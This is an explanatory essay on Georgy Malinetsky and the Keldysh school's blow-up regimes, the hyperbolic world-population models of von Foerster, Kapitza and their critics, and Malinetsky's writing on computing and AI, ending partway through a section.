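# Georgy Malinetsky on blow-up regimes, hyperbolic growth and the historical singularity

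## Growth that reaches infinity in finite time, from 1960 to the 1980s

Georgy Malinetsky (born 1956) is a Russian mathematician who heads the department for modelling nonlinear processes at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow. He studied physics at Moscow State University, then came to the institute as a postgraduate and worked under Alexander Samarskii and Sergey Kurdyumov on equations whose solutions become infinite in a finite time. In the birthday tribute *70 лет Георгию Геннадьевичу Малинецкому*, his colleague Podlazov (2026) traces Malinetsky's interests from heat and chaos to forecasting rare disasters, and later to mathematical history and artificial intelligence.

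Malinetsky's field is synergetics, the theory of self-organisation, which studies how order arises without outside direction in systems of many interacting parts. The German physicist Hermann Haken founded it in 1969 with the laser as his model case. The word is Greek for "joint action". According to the foreword to Malinetsky (2019), *Горизонты синергетики* (Horizons of Synergetics), Haken used it to mean both the appearance in a whole of properties that its parts lack and a way of working that needs specialists from several disciplines.

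This school, and Malinetsky in his later writing on history and technology, repeatedly considered what it means when a growth curve reaches infinity at a known date. No population or temperature can be infinite, so the curve must fail before that date, though it may have described the growth well for a very long time.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity N grows exponentially when it adds a constant percentage of itself in each unit of time:

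dN/dt = aN

The solution is N = N₀e^(at), where N₀ is the starting size. Each doubling takes the same time, ln 2/a, which is about 69 years when a is 1 percent a year. The curve gets very steep, but N is finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with size. The simplest case has a rate of N/C, where C is a constant:

dN/dt = N²/C

The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/N instead of N. Its rate of change is −(1/N²)(dN/dt), which equals −1/C, a constant. So 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a definite date, the blow-up time t_f. Turning the fraction over again gives

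N = C/(t_f − t)

The growth rate at any moment is then 1 divided by the number of years left before blow-up, so it is 2 percent a year with fifty years left and 10 percent with ten. The table takes C = 100 and starts a hundred years before blow-up, when N = 1. The last column shows exponential growth from the same starting size at a constant 1 percent a year.

| Year | Time left | Hyperbolic N | Growth rate per year | Exponential N |
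|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 2% | 1.65 |
| 75 | 25 | 4 | 4% | 2.12 |
| 87.5 | 12.5 | 8 | 8% | 2.40 |
| 93.75 | 6.25 | 16 | 16% | 2.55 |

Each doubling uses half the time left, so it takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into the hundred years, because 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on add up to 100. The exponential curve has grown less than threefold by then. Anyone with a few good data points can estimate t_f by plotting 1/N against the date and extending the line to zero, but the estimate is correct only if the line stays straight.

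### Friday, 13 November 2026

Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth. If the growth rate per head falls steadily as numbers rise, the population follows the S-shaped logistic curve and levels off. This curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes fairly well. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, took the opposite view of human beings in *Doomsday*, published in *Science* on 4 November 1960. They argued that people communicate and so can form coalitions. A large enough coalition is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and the more members it has, the better it copes. On this view, the growth rate per head should rise with numbers.

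To test the idea they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding those that they suspected of merely copying others. They then let the method of least squares choose three constants: the blow-up time, the scale and the exponent. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

with t in calendar years. Nothing in the method forced the exponent to come out so close to 1, the value for the simple hyperbola above. The typical deviation of the data from the curve was about 7 percent, which is small for two thousand years of rough estimates.

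The famous day, 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fraction 0.87 in the fitted date does fall in mid-November, but the date has a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The fit itself was serious. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This is good evidence that the pattern had held for a long time, but not that it would continue. They also reported that the formula breaks down when run backwards, because it puts the first human being some 200 billion years ago, far beyond any estimate of the age of the universe. They explained that the assumption of communicating people loses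 its meaning in the remote past.

Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted to stir up the argument about population control. Optimists of the time trusted technology to feed any number of people, while pessimists expected famine. Von Foerster's group agreed with the optimists about food, because the population curve had stayed smooth through several technological revolutions, but concluded that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, which they considered worse. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the average family to a little over two children. The paper's subtitle makes the prediction of an infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia.

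Growth did not continue that way. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculated that the formula implies a doubling time of roughly 30 years in 1960, five years in 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The formula gives a population of about 205 billion at the start of 2026. By the predicted date, the actual population had passed 8 billion, up from roughly 3 billion when the formula was published.

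It is harder to say when the curve failed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, put the break much earlier. In their equation, the sign of a single constant determines whether the growth rate per head rises or falls as the population grows, and in their fit that sign changes around 1970. The two dates are compatible because a change in the growth rate takes years to show in the total, and because the real population in 1960 was somewhat above the 2.8 billion the formula gives for that year. The total could therefore look right for two decades after growth had stopped following the formula.

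Cohen criticises von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula does leave this out, but the criticism is a little hard on the paper, which ends with a call for smaller families. Nothing in the paper suggests, however, that the change might come without a deliberate programme.

### Blow-up in a single equation

Kurdyumov (1928–2004) came to the same mathematics from physics. He spent his whole career at the Keldysh Institute, at first on the Soviet nuclear and missile programme and on controlled fusion, as Kurkina and Knyazeva (2013), in *С. П. Курдюмов и его эволюционная модель динамики сложных систем*, relate. In the 1970s he was modelling thermonuclear burning in plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have come apart into charged particles. Burning of this kind feeds itself, because a hotter plasma releases energy faster. Stripped to essentials, with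 u for temperature, the process is

du/dt = u^β, with β greater than 1

The method used for 1/N works again. The quantity 1/u^(β−1) falls in a straight line, and from a starting temperature u₀ it reaches zero at

t_f = 1/((β − 1)u₀^(β−1))

With β = 2 and u₀ = 1, the blow-up time is 1, and doubling the starting temperature reduces it to ½. With β = 1.1 and u₀ = 1, it is 10. The blow-up time tends to infinity as β falls towards 1, so exponential growth, where β = 1, is the borderline case that does not blow up. The 1960 population formula belongs to the same family, with β = 2.01.

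Kurdyumov's school called such a solution, in which some quantity becomes infinite in finite time, a *режим с обострением*, or blow-up regime. Some English translations use "peaking" instead, including the title of a long survey by Galaktionov, Dorodnitsyn and colleagues (1986), *A quasilinear equation of heat conduction with a source*.

### Heat that spreads, stays or shrinks

A real plasma extends in space, and heat flows from hot places to cold ones. In 1963 Samarskii and a colleague, Sobol, found by numerical experiment that this flow does not always smooth out a hot spot. The school's standard book, *Blow-up in quasilinear parabolic equations*, first published in Russian in 1987, treats a case of this kind, and Alikakos (1996) sets out the solution in a review of the book.

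Suppose that a material conducts heat in proportion to the square of its temperature, so that cold material hardly conducts at all. Heat the wall at x = 0 so that its temperature follows 1/√(t_f − t). The temperature inside is then

u = (1 − x/2)/√(t_f − t) for x up to 2, and zero beyond

At every moment the profile is a straight line from the wall down to zero at x = 2. Every point between the wall and x = 2 heats up without limit as t approaches t_f, but no heat ever passes x = 2. The school called this localisation.

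In 1974 Kurdyumov posed the problem for a medium that also produces its own heat. In one dimension the equation is

∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x(u^σ ∂u/∂x) + u^β

The first term on the right is conduction, which strengthens with temperature when σ is above zero, and the second is the heat source. Conduction spreads heat out, while the source adds more heat where it is already hot, so the outcome depends on which of the two strengthens more as the temperature rises.

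Dimova, Dimova and Vasileva (2013), in *Structures and waves in a nonlinear heat-conducting medium*, describe self-similar solutions, which keep their shape while their height and width change. The height is proportional to the fraction of time left before blow-up, 1 − t/t_f, raised to the power −1/(β − 1), and the width to the same fraction raised to the power (β − σ − 1)/(2(β − 1)). The width therefore shrinks if β − σ − 1 is positive, stays constant if it is zero, and grows if it is negative. The last two columns below show the results for σ = 2 when 1 percent of the time to blow-up remains, with the starting width and peak temperature set at 1.

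| Condition | Regime | What the heat does | Example | Width | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β < σ + 1 | HS | Spreads through all of space | β = 2.4 | 2.7 | 27 |
| β = σ + 1 | S | Stays within a fixed width | β = 3 | 1 | 10 |
| β > σ + 1 | LS | Shrinks towards a point | β = 3.6 | 0.59 | 5.9 |

In the HS regime the temperature becomes infinite everywhere at once. In the S regime it becomes infinite only inside a strip 2π√(σ + 1)/σ wide, about 5.4 when σ = 2, and the medium outside stays cold. In the LS regime it becomes infinite at only a single point. Dimova and colleagues state the LS result for β below σ + 1 + 2/n, where n is the number of spatial dimensions.

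In the LS regime, the medium can support not only the simple hot spot with one peak but also a limited number of complex structures, whose several peaks burn in step and blow up together. This property mattered a good deal to Kurdyumov. In one dimension, with σ = 2 and β = 3.6, there are four forms, including the simple one. The complex structures are metastable, so they can hold their shape until very near the blow-up time and then break down into simple ones. In his early research, Malinetsky helped build the theory of how such heat structures interact in two or more dimensions. Podlazov credits this work with showing that blow-up structures can arise even when the nonlinearity is fairly weak.

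### Plasma, combustion and the limits of the solution

The two exponents describe real materials. Dimova and colleagues give σ = 2.5 and β up to 5.2 for thermonuclear burning in a plasma where electrons carry the heat. The dividing value of β is then 3.5, so such a plasma can fall into any of the three regimes. For the very hot plasma of stars, where radiation carries the heat, σ is about 6.5. Chemical reactors in which a product speeds up its own formation have σ = 0 and β between 2 and 3.

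The main practical aim was fusion. It would help greatly if the fuel kept its heat in one place without walls, and localisation seemed to offer that. The fuel also had to be compressed, but squeezing a gas abruptly sends shock waves through it, which waste energy as heat. Zmitrenko, Kurdyumov and Mikhailov (1986), in *Теория режимов с обострением в сжимаемых средах*, describe how a piston can avoid these shocks if its pressure rises in a blow-up regime, as a negative power of t_f − t. A finite mass of gas then reaches any chosen density using the least energy.

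Laboratory evidence for localisation came much later. Kokodii and Pogorelov (2020), in *Heat localization in the medium in blow-up regime*, report an experimental proof of metastable localisation, in which heat stays in place for a limited time. This supports the claim that localisation occurs, which is much weaker than the claim that temperature becomes infinite.

The school treated blow-up as an approximation. Zmitrenko and colleagues describe blow-up regimes as "asymptotics", the forms that a medium's behaviour approaches as a process develops, and state that the solution exists only from the start of the process up to t_f. Their account of plasma shows that other processes can limit growth before then. In the 1960s the institute's computations had revealed T-layers, thin sheets of plasma in which electric current concentrates and which heat themselves far above their surroundings. Shock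 waves, the plasma's motion, conduction and radiation all carried energy out of the layer and held back its growth.

As t_f approaches, solutions of the equation that began differently grow more alike, so the self-similar formula describes them more accurately. But the plasma's temperature also climbs into a range where effects that the equation leaves out can no longer be ignored. The formula therefore works best after the starting conditions have ceased to matter and before the omitted effects become dominant. The equation alone cannot be used to determine when those effects become dominant.

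Kurdyumov thought the theory applied well beyond plasma. From a 1979 preprint onwards, he treated blow-up as a general pattern in open systems with positive feedback, and he came to include markets, the spread of information and human society. Kurkina and Knyazeva, who admired him, attributed this to a scientist's deep intuition. "Intuition" seems the right word, because the exponents σ and β come from the physics of the material in the case of heat, but for a human population someone would have to find them in the historical record. Sergey Kapitza took up that task with an equation in which β is 2.

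## Kapitza's population model and the demographic transition, 1992 to 2026

Sergey Kapitza (1928–2012), a physicist at the Institute for Physical Problems in Moscow, took up demography late in his career. Demographers usually forecast world population by dividing the world into regions, making assumptions about how births and deaths will change in each, and adding up the results. Kapitza thought this worked for one or two generations at most. In *A mathematical model for global population growth* (Kapitza, 1992), he instead treated humanity as a single system described by one number, its total population N, and tried to cover its whole history.

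### From the hyperbola to a levelling curve

Kapitza assumed that population growth was self-similar, meaning that the percentage change in population always bears the same ratio to the percentage change in the time left before blow-up. Exponential growth is not self-similar because it has a fixed time scale, the doubling time. Self-similarity leads to a power law, which with the exponent set to 1 gives the hyperbola of 1960, in which N²/C people are added each year.

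Kapitza attributed the square in his growth law to information passing between people, since N people can form about N²/2 pairs. His later article *Модель роста населения земли и предвидимое будущее цивилизации* contrasts ideas with goods. Trading goods leaves the total stock unchanged, but when two people exchange ideas, each gains one and keeps their own. He insisted that the law held only for the world as a whole, never for a single country.

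Kapitza knew that the formula was absurd at both ends. Just before the blow-up in 2025 the population would have to double in less than a year, and 20 billion years ago there would already have been ten people, presumably cosmologists, he joked, watching the Big Bang. The formula takes no account of how long people live and how long they need to raise children, so he added a constant τ (tau) to represent this. In the pure hyperbola, the yearly increase is C/(t_f − t)². Kapitza replaced it with

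dN/dt = C/((t₁ − t)² + τ²)

where t₁ is a critical year. Centuries before t₁, the τ² hardly matters and the population follows the hyperbola. At t₁ the denominator is τ² instead of zero, so the yearly increase reaches a finite maximum and then declines. Adding up the increases gives

N = K² arccot((t₁ − t)/τ), with K² = C/τ

The arccotangent is an angle that starts near zero, reaches π/2 at t₁ and approaches π long afterwards. The population at t₁ is therefore exactly half its ceiling of πK².

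Kapitza's preferred fit of 1996 had τ = 42 years, t₁ = 2007 and K of about 67,000, which makes K² about 4.5 billion. The curve passes 3.5 billion in 1965, 7 billion in 2007 and 10.4 billion in 2049, and levels off at 14 billion. Kapitza interpreted K as the size of a group in which people act collectively, and compared it to a city district. The analogy is loose, because K comes from the fit and not from any measurement of cities.

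Kapitza used the same constants to date the start of growth. He assumed that the population never grew more slowly than one person per τ years, which puts the start 4.4 million years ago, roughly when the ancestors of humans separated from those of apes. The match is striking because the constants were fitted to modern data, but one extra individual per generation is an odd description of an emerging species.

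### The "systemic singularity"

The demographic transition is the change from high death and birth rates to low ones, during which population growth first speeds up and then slows. In *Global Population Blow-Up and After*, Kapitza (2006) calls it a "systemic singularity" caused by the system's own pattern of growth rather than a lack of resources. The Club of Rome, which had become famous for the opposite view with *The Limits to Growth*, published Kapitza's work.

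Kapitza reasoned that 42 years before blow-up, the yearly increase in the pure hyperbola is large enough to double the population within 42 years. Once growth over a single generation is comparable to the population itself, the hyperbolic law has to break down, however much food there is. He also argued that food was plentiful. In rich countries 2 or 3 percent of people could feed the rest, and he thought that Argentina, farmed to the limit by modern methods, could feed the world.

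Kapitza may well have been right about food, but his equation cannot show it because it has no term for resources. He got the figure of 42 years for τ by fitting the curve to population data, and it depends mainly on the recent decades in which growth was already slowing. It is not a biological limit, since some national populations have doubled in about 25 years, as Malthus already knew. In 1996 Kapitza himself listed variants with τ between 25 and 55 years and population ceilings between 10 and 25 billion. All of them gave a 1990 population of between 5.1 and 5.3 billion, so it was hardly possible to tell from the data then available whether the ceiling was 10 billion or 25 billion.

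### Where the hyperbola failed

K²τ is about 1.89 × 10¹¹, so with a blow-up time of 2025, the hyperbola without the cut-off is N = 189/(2025 − t), with N in billions. The table compares it with recorded population.

| Population | Year by the formula | Recorded year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1836 | Between 1804 and 1830, by different estimates |
| 2 billion | 1931 | Late 1920s |
| 4 billion | 1978 | 1974 |
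| 5 billion | 1987 | 1987 |
| 6 billion | 1994 | 1999 |
| 8 billion | 2001 | 2022 |

The real population was slightly above the formula's figure until 1987, when the two were equal, and then fell far below it. The growth rates had crossed earlier, around 1973 on the UN estimates that Kapitza used. The real rate peaked at 2.2 percent a year in 1963, when the formula gives 1.6 percent. By 1987 the real rate was about 1.7 percent, while the formula gives 2.6 percent.

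Kapitza's cut-off curve does better because it slows down, but it does so too late. In the 1996 version, the percentage growth rate peaks in 1989 and the yearly increase peaks at 105 million people in 2007. The actual growth rate peaked in 1963, and the actual yearly increase peaked at 88 million in 1989.

### Why the critical year moves

The dates 2025 and 2026 are blow-up times. The 1960 fit gave late 2026. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner set the exponent at exactly 1, which gave 2025 and practically the same curve.

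Kapitza's critical years, 2007 and 2000, mark the middle of the transition, when the yearly increase is greatest but the population is still finite. The cut-off τ also makes the critical year earlier. For any given critical year, a curve with τ runs below the pure hyperbola, so it has to start its steep climb earlier to pass through the same recorded populations, and a larger τ causes a bigger shift. With τ = 42, the best-fitting year was 2007. In the later article, Kapitza used τ = 45 and K = 62,000, and states that introducing τ moves the critical year from 2025 to 2000. The population ceiling πK² is then 12 billion, and an English essay by Kapitza gives it as 10 to 12 billion.

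As a forecast, a blow-up time is the latest date by which population must have stopped following the hyperbola, while Kapitza's critical year is an estimate of when population growth stops accelerating and begins to slow.

### Information, heat and life-saving technologies

In 1997 Kapitza, Kurdyumov and Malinetsky published *Синергетика и прогнозы будущего* (Synergetics and Forecasts of the Future), which combined the population model with the Keldysh school's work on blow-up. Malinetsky's colleague Podlazov cites the book as a source for Kapitza's "demographic imperative", the principle that humanity's own development, not outside conditions, determines its growth. Development here meant the exchange of information between pairs of people.

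Kurdyumov wanted to model how population is distributed geographically. *Blow-up regimes in a demographic system* (Belavin and Kurdyumov, 2000) belongs to a series of papers that reuse the equation for heat in a medium with a source. Belavin, Knyazeva and Kurkina explain in *Математическое моделирование глобальной динамики мирового сообщества* that the temperature u becomes the number of people per unit of area, conduction becomes their spread over the land, and the heat source becomes growth through communication. They hoped to explain the settlement of the Earth, the growth of cities and the rise and fall of empires. They also concluded that several futures were possible over the next 30 to 100 years.

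The model adds geography, but it does not test the hyperbola, because its constants were chosen to make the total population follow it. Many combinations of constants give this result. On a flat surface, the total is proportional to peak density times occupied area. With σ = 1 and β = 2, the area stays fixed and the density rises as 1/(t_f − t). With σ = 2 and β = 2.5, the density rises as 1/(t_f − t)^(2/3) and the area as 1/(t_f − t)^(1/3), so the total is again a hyperbola. The two cases therefore cannot be distinguished using historical population totals. The text includes Kapitza's comments in curly brackets. In one of them he asks, with three question marks, whether demography needs the term "burning".

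Podlazov (2018), in *Глобальная демографическая теория*, found Kapitza's explanation incomplete because it did not make clear how exchanging information produces more people. He also argued that the exchange should only get stronger as the population grows, so it could not explain why growth slowed. Podlazov replaced information with "life-saving technologies", by which he meant any knowledge that prevents or postpones death, from medicine to government. In his example, a large predator eats a lone man, but ten people mostly escape, a hundred drive it off, and a million catch the last remaining predators for the zoo.

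Podlazov measures the level of these technologies, p, by how far they have reduced the yearly death rate. Two assumptions follow:

dp/dt = Np/C and N = Cp

People develop new technologies from existing ones, and the population quickly grows to the number that the technologies can support. Substituting the second equation into the first gives dN/dt = N²/C, Kapitza's law. Population has a ceiling because the death rate cannot fall below zero. Podlazov estimates the original death rate at 6 percent a year, based on the survival of chimpanzees, and the lowest achievable rate at about 1 percent. Technology can therefore save at most 5 percent of the population a year, and with C at 200 billion the limit is 10 billion people, give or take 2 billion.

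This is an improvement, because the ceiling no longer depends on the curve's recent bend. But Podlazov assumes half of the transition, the fall in the birth rate, without deriving it. The population is constant at the ceiling, so births must equal deaths, which means that the birth rate has also fallen from 6 percent to 1 percent.

To match the actual slowdown, he adds a formula for the changing age structure. The resulting curve fits the growth rates much better than Kapitza's, though it has six adjustable constants where Kapitza's has three.

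### Vishnevsky's objections

The demographer Anatoly Vishnevsky had noticed the long acceleration himself, and after his 1982 book he looked for a mathematician who could model it. He discussed it with Kapitza several times, told him frankly that Kapitza's model was unsatisfactory, and stayed on good terms with him. Vishnevsky answered Podlazov in the same journal issue with *Демографический переход и гипотеза гиперболического роста населения* (2018).

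Vishnevsky began with the data on world population, for which estimates range from 5 to 24 million in 5000 BC and from 50 to 154 million in 1000 BC. Scholars who had little evidence filled the gaps with what seemed plausible to them, so a smooth curve through their figures partly reproduces their expectations. Vishnevsky preferred to describe population history as a series of jumps and pauses. Toolmaking, farming and industry each started a surge, and growth then slowed as people reached a new limit. Europe's population, for example, hardly grew in the first thousand years AD.

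Podlazov had read similar estimates differently. In his article, a hyperbola fitted to the years from 1600 to 1960 agrees tolerably with estimates going back 1.6 million years, and the noticeable departures coincide with the ice age and with warm periods. He argues that a pattern so old cannot come from economics or culture, which appeared late. This argument is fair if the pattern is real, but a logarithmic graph covering a million years makes important errors hard to see. Kapitza's later version gives 185 million people for the year 1000, while the estimates he quotes range from 275 to 345 million.

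Even a perfect fit would leave the cause open. Karev, in *Dynamics of Inhomogeneous Populations and Global Demography Models*, proves that the same hyperbola can arise without any cooperation between people. Suppose that humanity consists of many groups, each growing exponentially at its own fixed rate a, and that the starting shares of the groups decline with a as e^(−sa). The faster groups gradually make up more of the total, so the average rate rises, and the total comes out as

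N = N₀/(1 − t/s)

This is a hyperbola with its blow-up at t = s. It becomes infinite only because the formula lets a few groups have unlimited growth rates. When Karev caps the rate at about 10 percent a year, the total stays finite at every date. His assumptions are no more realistic than Kapitza's, since no group keeps the same growth rate for millennia. But they are enough to show that population growth can follow a square law without everyone in the world interacting with everyone else.

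Vishnevsky accepts that the world's population now forms one system, but he argues that its growth accelerated in the past because it was the sum of fairly isolated populations, more and more of which had entered a phase of growth. Kapitza thought that trade and migration had always connected the main regions, and pointed out that the Americas developed more slowly while they were cut off. Podlazov adds that technologies cross borders easily and that sharing does not use them up.

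The isolation of the Americas is a difficulty for the square law. If two equal populations live apart, each grows by (N/2)²/C, so together they add only half as many people as a single connected population of N would. C can therefore stay constant throughout history only if the amount of contact between populations also stays roughly constant. Karev noticed a related paradox, that the law held when humanity lived in scattered groups and failed just as most of the world was becoming an "information community".

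The two sides disagree most about births. For Kapitza and Podlazov, the slowdown is the first break in a law that had held since the Stone Age. Vishnevsky regards the preceding explosion as the exception, because high mortality had kept the population in check for most of history. When medicine and better living conditions reduced deaths, families eventually had fewer children, and births and deaths began to balance again at a lower level. He notes that the demographer Frank Notestein forecast in 1945, without using a hyperbolic model, that growth would speed up until 1970 and then drop sharply.

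The evidence favours Vishnevsky here. The world's death rate went on falling after growth peaked in 1963, which alone would have raised growth, so the whole slowdown must come from fewer births. Why births fell is less certain. Other scholars credit schooling, contraception and pensions, and Vishnevsky replies that they may be confusing cause and effect. A return to balance also does not easily explain why births in many countries have dropped well below the level that replaces the parents. Vishnevsky answers that those countries belong to a world population that is still growing too fast, so he ends up relying on the single world system too.

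### The curve in 2025 and 2026

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the 1960 test with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He found hyperbolic growth only between about 1700 and 2000. Growth was roughly exponential before 3000 BC, then accelerated gently for almost five thousand years. Around 1700 the yearly increase became about four times as large as the earlier trend implied for a population of the same size, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This supports Vishnevsky's view that growth had distinct phases, and it is hard to reconcile with a single law of growth since the Palaeolithic.

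The hyperbola of 1700 to 2000 points to a blow-up in 2030. After 2000 the line for 1/N bends away from zero, and Yakovenko describes the bend with a new formula:

N = C/√((t_s − t)² + τ²)

Here t_s is 2030, τ is 32 years and C is 263 billion. The square root keeps the population finite, with a maximum of C/τ, or 8.23 billion people, in 2030. The formula is symmetrical around that year, so the population then falls as fast as it rose.

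The United Nations' 2024 projections instead show the population growing to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then declining slightly. They put it at 8.3 billion in 2026, already above Yakovenko's peak. He used World Bank totals, which are a little lower than the UN's, but even so, growth would have to stop within four years for his forecast to hold. The table compares the forecasts, in billions, with Yakovenko's figures calculated from his formula.

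| Year | Kapitza, 1996 version | Kapitza, later version | Yakovenko | UN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| 2050 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| 2100 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 3.4 | 10.2 |

Kapitza's later version has held up well. Its figure for 2025 was closer to the actual population than the UN projection of 8.5 billion he printed beside it, and its figure for 2050 agrees with the UN's current projection. The two diverge after 2050 because his curve can only rise toward its ceiling, while the UN expects births to fall far enough for the population to shrink.

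## What Malinetsky says about technology and AI, 2019 to 2026

Malinetsky was more interested in what would follow the slowdown in population growth than in its causes, which demographers were debating. He had worked on this question with Kapitza and Kurdyumov in the 1990s, and from 2019 his answer increasingly involved computers and AI. He wrote mostly for cultural journals, political clubs and newspapers, often with colleagues. These texts contain little new mathematics. They use the concepts of synergetics to interpret history, so their conclusions depend heavily on how well those concepts fit.

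### Bifurcation points and the forecast horizon

Malinetsky (2019) set out the main concepts in *Может ли Россия пройти сквозь «чёрную дыру»?* (Can Russia Pass Through the "Black Hole"?), an essay for the journal of the Izborsk Club, a group of nationalist and conservative Russian intellectuals. One is the bifurcation point, a parameter value at which the number or stability of a system's possible states changes. Malinetsky traces the idea to Carl Jacobi, who in 1834 studied how the shape of a spinning celestial body depends on its speed. A simpler example is a ruler pressed from both ends, which stays straight until the load reaches a critical value. It then bows to one side, and a tiny nudge determines which side.

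Malinetsky argued that the industrial age was ending and that the world had reached a point where chance, small groups or even individuals could decide its path. He gave Chernobyl as an example of how much a few people can now do in a day. But he names no parameter for society comparable to the load on a ruler, which an engineer can measure and compare with the calculated load at which the ruler buckles. His claim amounts to saying that a lot is still undecided, which may be true but is not a mathematical result.

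He took another limit on prediction from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who found in 1963 that even a simple model of convection could behave chaotically. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so better measurements extend the forecast horizon only slightly. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, an error of 1 percent reaches 100 percent in about 13 days, and measurements ten times as accurate extend this to only 20 days. Malinetsky puts the horizon for the atmosphere at two to three weeks.

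Some long-range forecasts are still possible. Nobody can predict the weather in Moscow on a particular day next January, but it will probably be cold. Synergetics has a similar idea in its "order parameters", a few leading quantities that come to govern the rest of a system. In Kapitza's model, the order parameter is total population.

The "black hole" is a looser comparison. Malinetsky writes that near the limits of existing technologies, goals and values must change, as space and time do near a black hole. He portrays AI in the essay mainly as an idol, comparing consumer society's treatment of AI and big data to the stranded boys' worship of a pig's head in William Golding's *Lord of the Flies*.

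### "Last questions" and fast machines

A year later, Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov (2020) turned this suspicion into a definite warning. In *Искусственный интеллект как проблема культуры* (Artificial Intelligence as a Problem of Culture), they fear that people will hand machines the "last questions", above all decisions about nuclear war. They quote an expert who expected AI systems to exchange millions of messages in the time two leaders need for a telephone call. In response, they cite the novelist Stanisław Lem, who wrote that incredibly fast systems make mistakes incredibly fast. They argue that once a computer error can decide the fate of the world, the end is only a matter of time.

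Their conclusion follows if the risk stays constant. At 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and over longer periods it falls towards zero. The conclusion fails if humanity keeps reducing the risk. They hoped it would, and cited the bans on chemical and biological weapons as precedents.

They are less convincing on what a machine could not decide. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects get three years each if both deny the crime and one year each if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect gets five years and the other goes free. The authors write that no calculation can tell a suspect what to do, but denial always gives the shorter sentence. A suspect who denies goes free instead of serving one year if the other confesses, and serves three years instead of five if the other denies. Two calculating machines would both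 deny and serve three years each, instead of the one year they would get by both confessing. This supports the warning better than the claim that calculation gives no answer, because the machines find a definite answer that leaves both worse off.

The article credits the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark with the view that people should worry less about strong AI, which would surpass and manipulate them, than about primitive AI. In a conflict between nuclear powers, primitive AI could wreck economies and political systems long before more advanced AI existed. Speed and misplaced trust are enough to create this danger, so it remains even as AI becomes more capable, though strong AI is now harder to treat as the more distant threat.

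In *On the applied mathematics, artificial intelligence and computer calculations development*, Malinetsky and Smolin (2021) discussed artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual task. They wanted limited systems that could learn to solve many problems and cooperate with people, not devices with magical powers. They also said that huge increases in computing power had brought no breakthroughs on complex problems, and that neural networks and quantum computers could at best help with the "tasks of the past".

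Much of this is now out of date. Malinetsky opened an October 2026 newspaper column, *Зеркало реальности* (The Mirror of Reality), with the news that AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. He also cited an open letter in which, on his reading, 25 Fields Medal winners rejected a place for AI in mathematical research. He could keep the distinction, since a Millennium problem is a task of the past, but the claim that neural networks and more computing power bring no breakthroughs is now much harder to defend.

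### Computing as a "third nature"

In his report *Цивилизационные вызовы и большие научно-технические проекты России* (Civilisational Challenges and Russia's Large Scientific and Technical Projects), Malinetsky (2023) called the biosphere the first nature, the world of machines the second, and computing a third that humanity was now entering. He presented neural networks as a success for his own field. Kurdyumov used to tell his students to wait ten or twenty years and see self-organisation change the world. Malinetsky explained that the brain's 86 billion neurons are fairly ordinary cells, and that its abilities come from the connections that form between them during learning, which artificial networks imitate. The *Conference publications* of MCE, a Russian conference series, list a 2025 contribution by him whose title mentions consciousness, self-organisation and AI.

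The comparison is partly right. Nobody sets the connections in a network one by one, but training adjusts them to reduce an error that the developers have defined, so the order depends on outside direction. Malinetsky is also wrong about his favourite example, the program that beat the go champion Ke Jie in May 2017. He repeatedly writes that it had learned only by playing against itself, but that version of AlphaGo had begun with human games. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them.

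Malinetsky also discussed Moore's law, by which the number of elements on a chip, and with it computing speed, doubles every two years. This growth is exponential, so it has no blow-up time. He said computers have become 10¹⁸ times faster since the first machines. That is about 60 doublings, which would take 120 years at Moore's pace. Either much of the gain came from other sources, such as running many processors at once, or the figure is too high.

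Malinetsky says that the time of Moore's law has passed because chips are approaching physical and economic limits. He calls this the "second law of Moore". He estimated that Russia was about 20 years behind the leaders in microelectronics, and saw their slowdown as an opportunity for it to catch up. But AI can keep improving even if chips don't, because developers can use more chips and better methods. AI has advanced very quickly since he gave the report.

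### The "sharpest turn" in history

Malinetsky connected all this to the population curve in two articles. *Развитие культуры и императивы новой реальности* (The Development of Culture and the Imperatives of a New Reality; Volnov and Malinetsky, 2023) describes the hyperbolic law as the spring that had driven all human development for more than 200,000 years. *Искусственный интеллект и революция в культуре* (Artificial Intelligence and the Revolution in Culture; Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina, 2025) gives the fullest account of the connection.

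They begin with the exponential growth described by Malthus, which fits species from amoebas to elephants as long as resources are plentiful. The human population instead followed Kapitza's equation, with a blow-up time of 2025. They attribute the difference to self-organisation. People can recruit large numbers of strangers to solve common problems, and they pass life-saving techniques between regions and generations. Language, religion, printing and the internet are mainly tools that make this easier.

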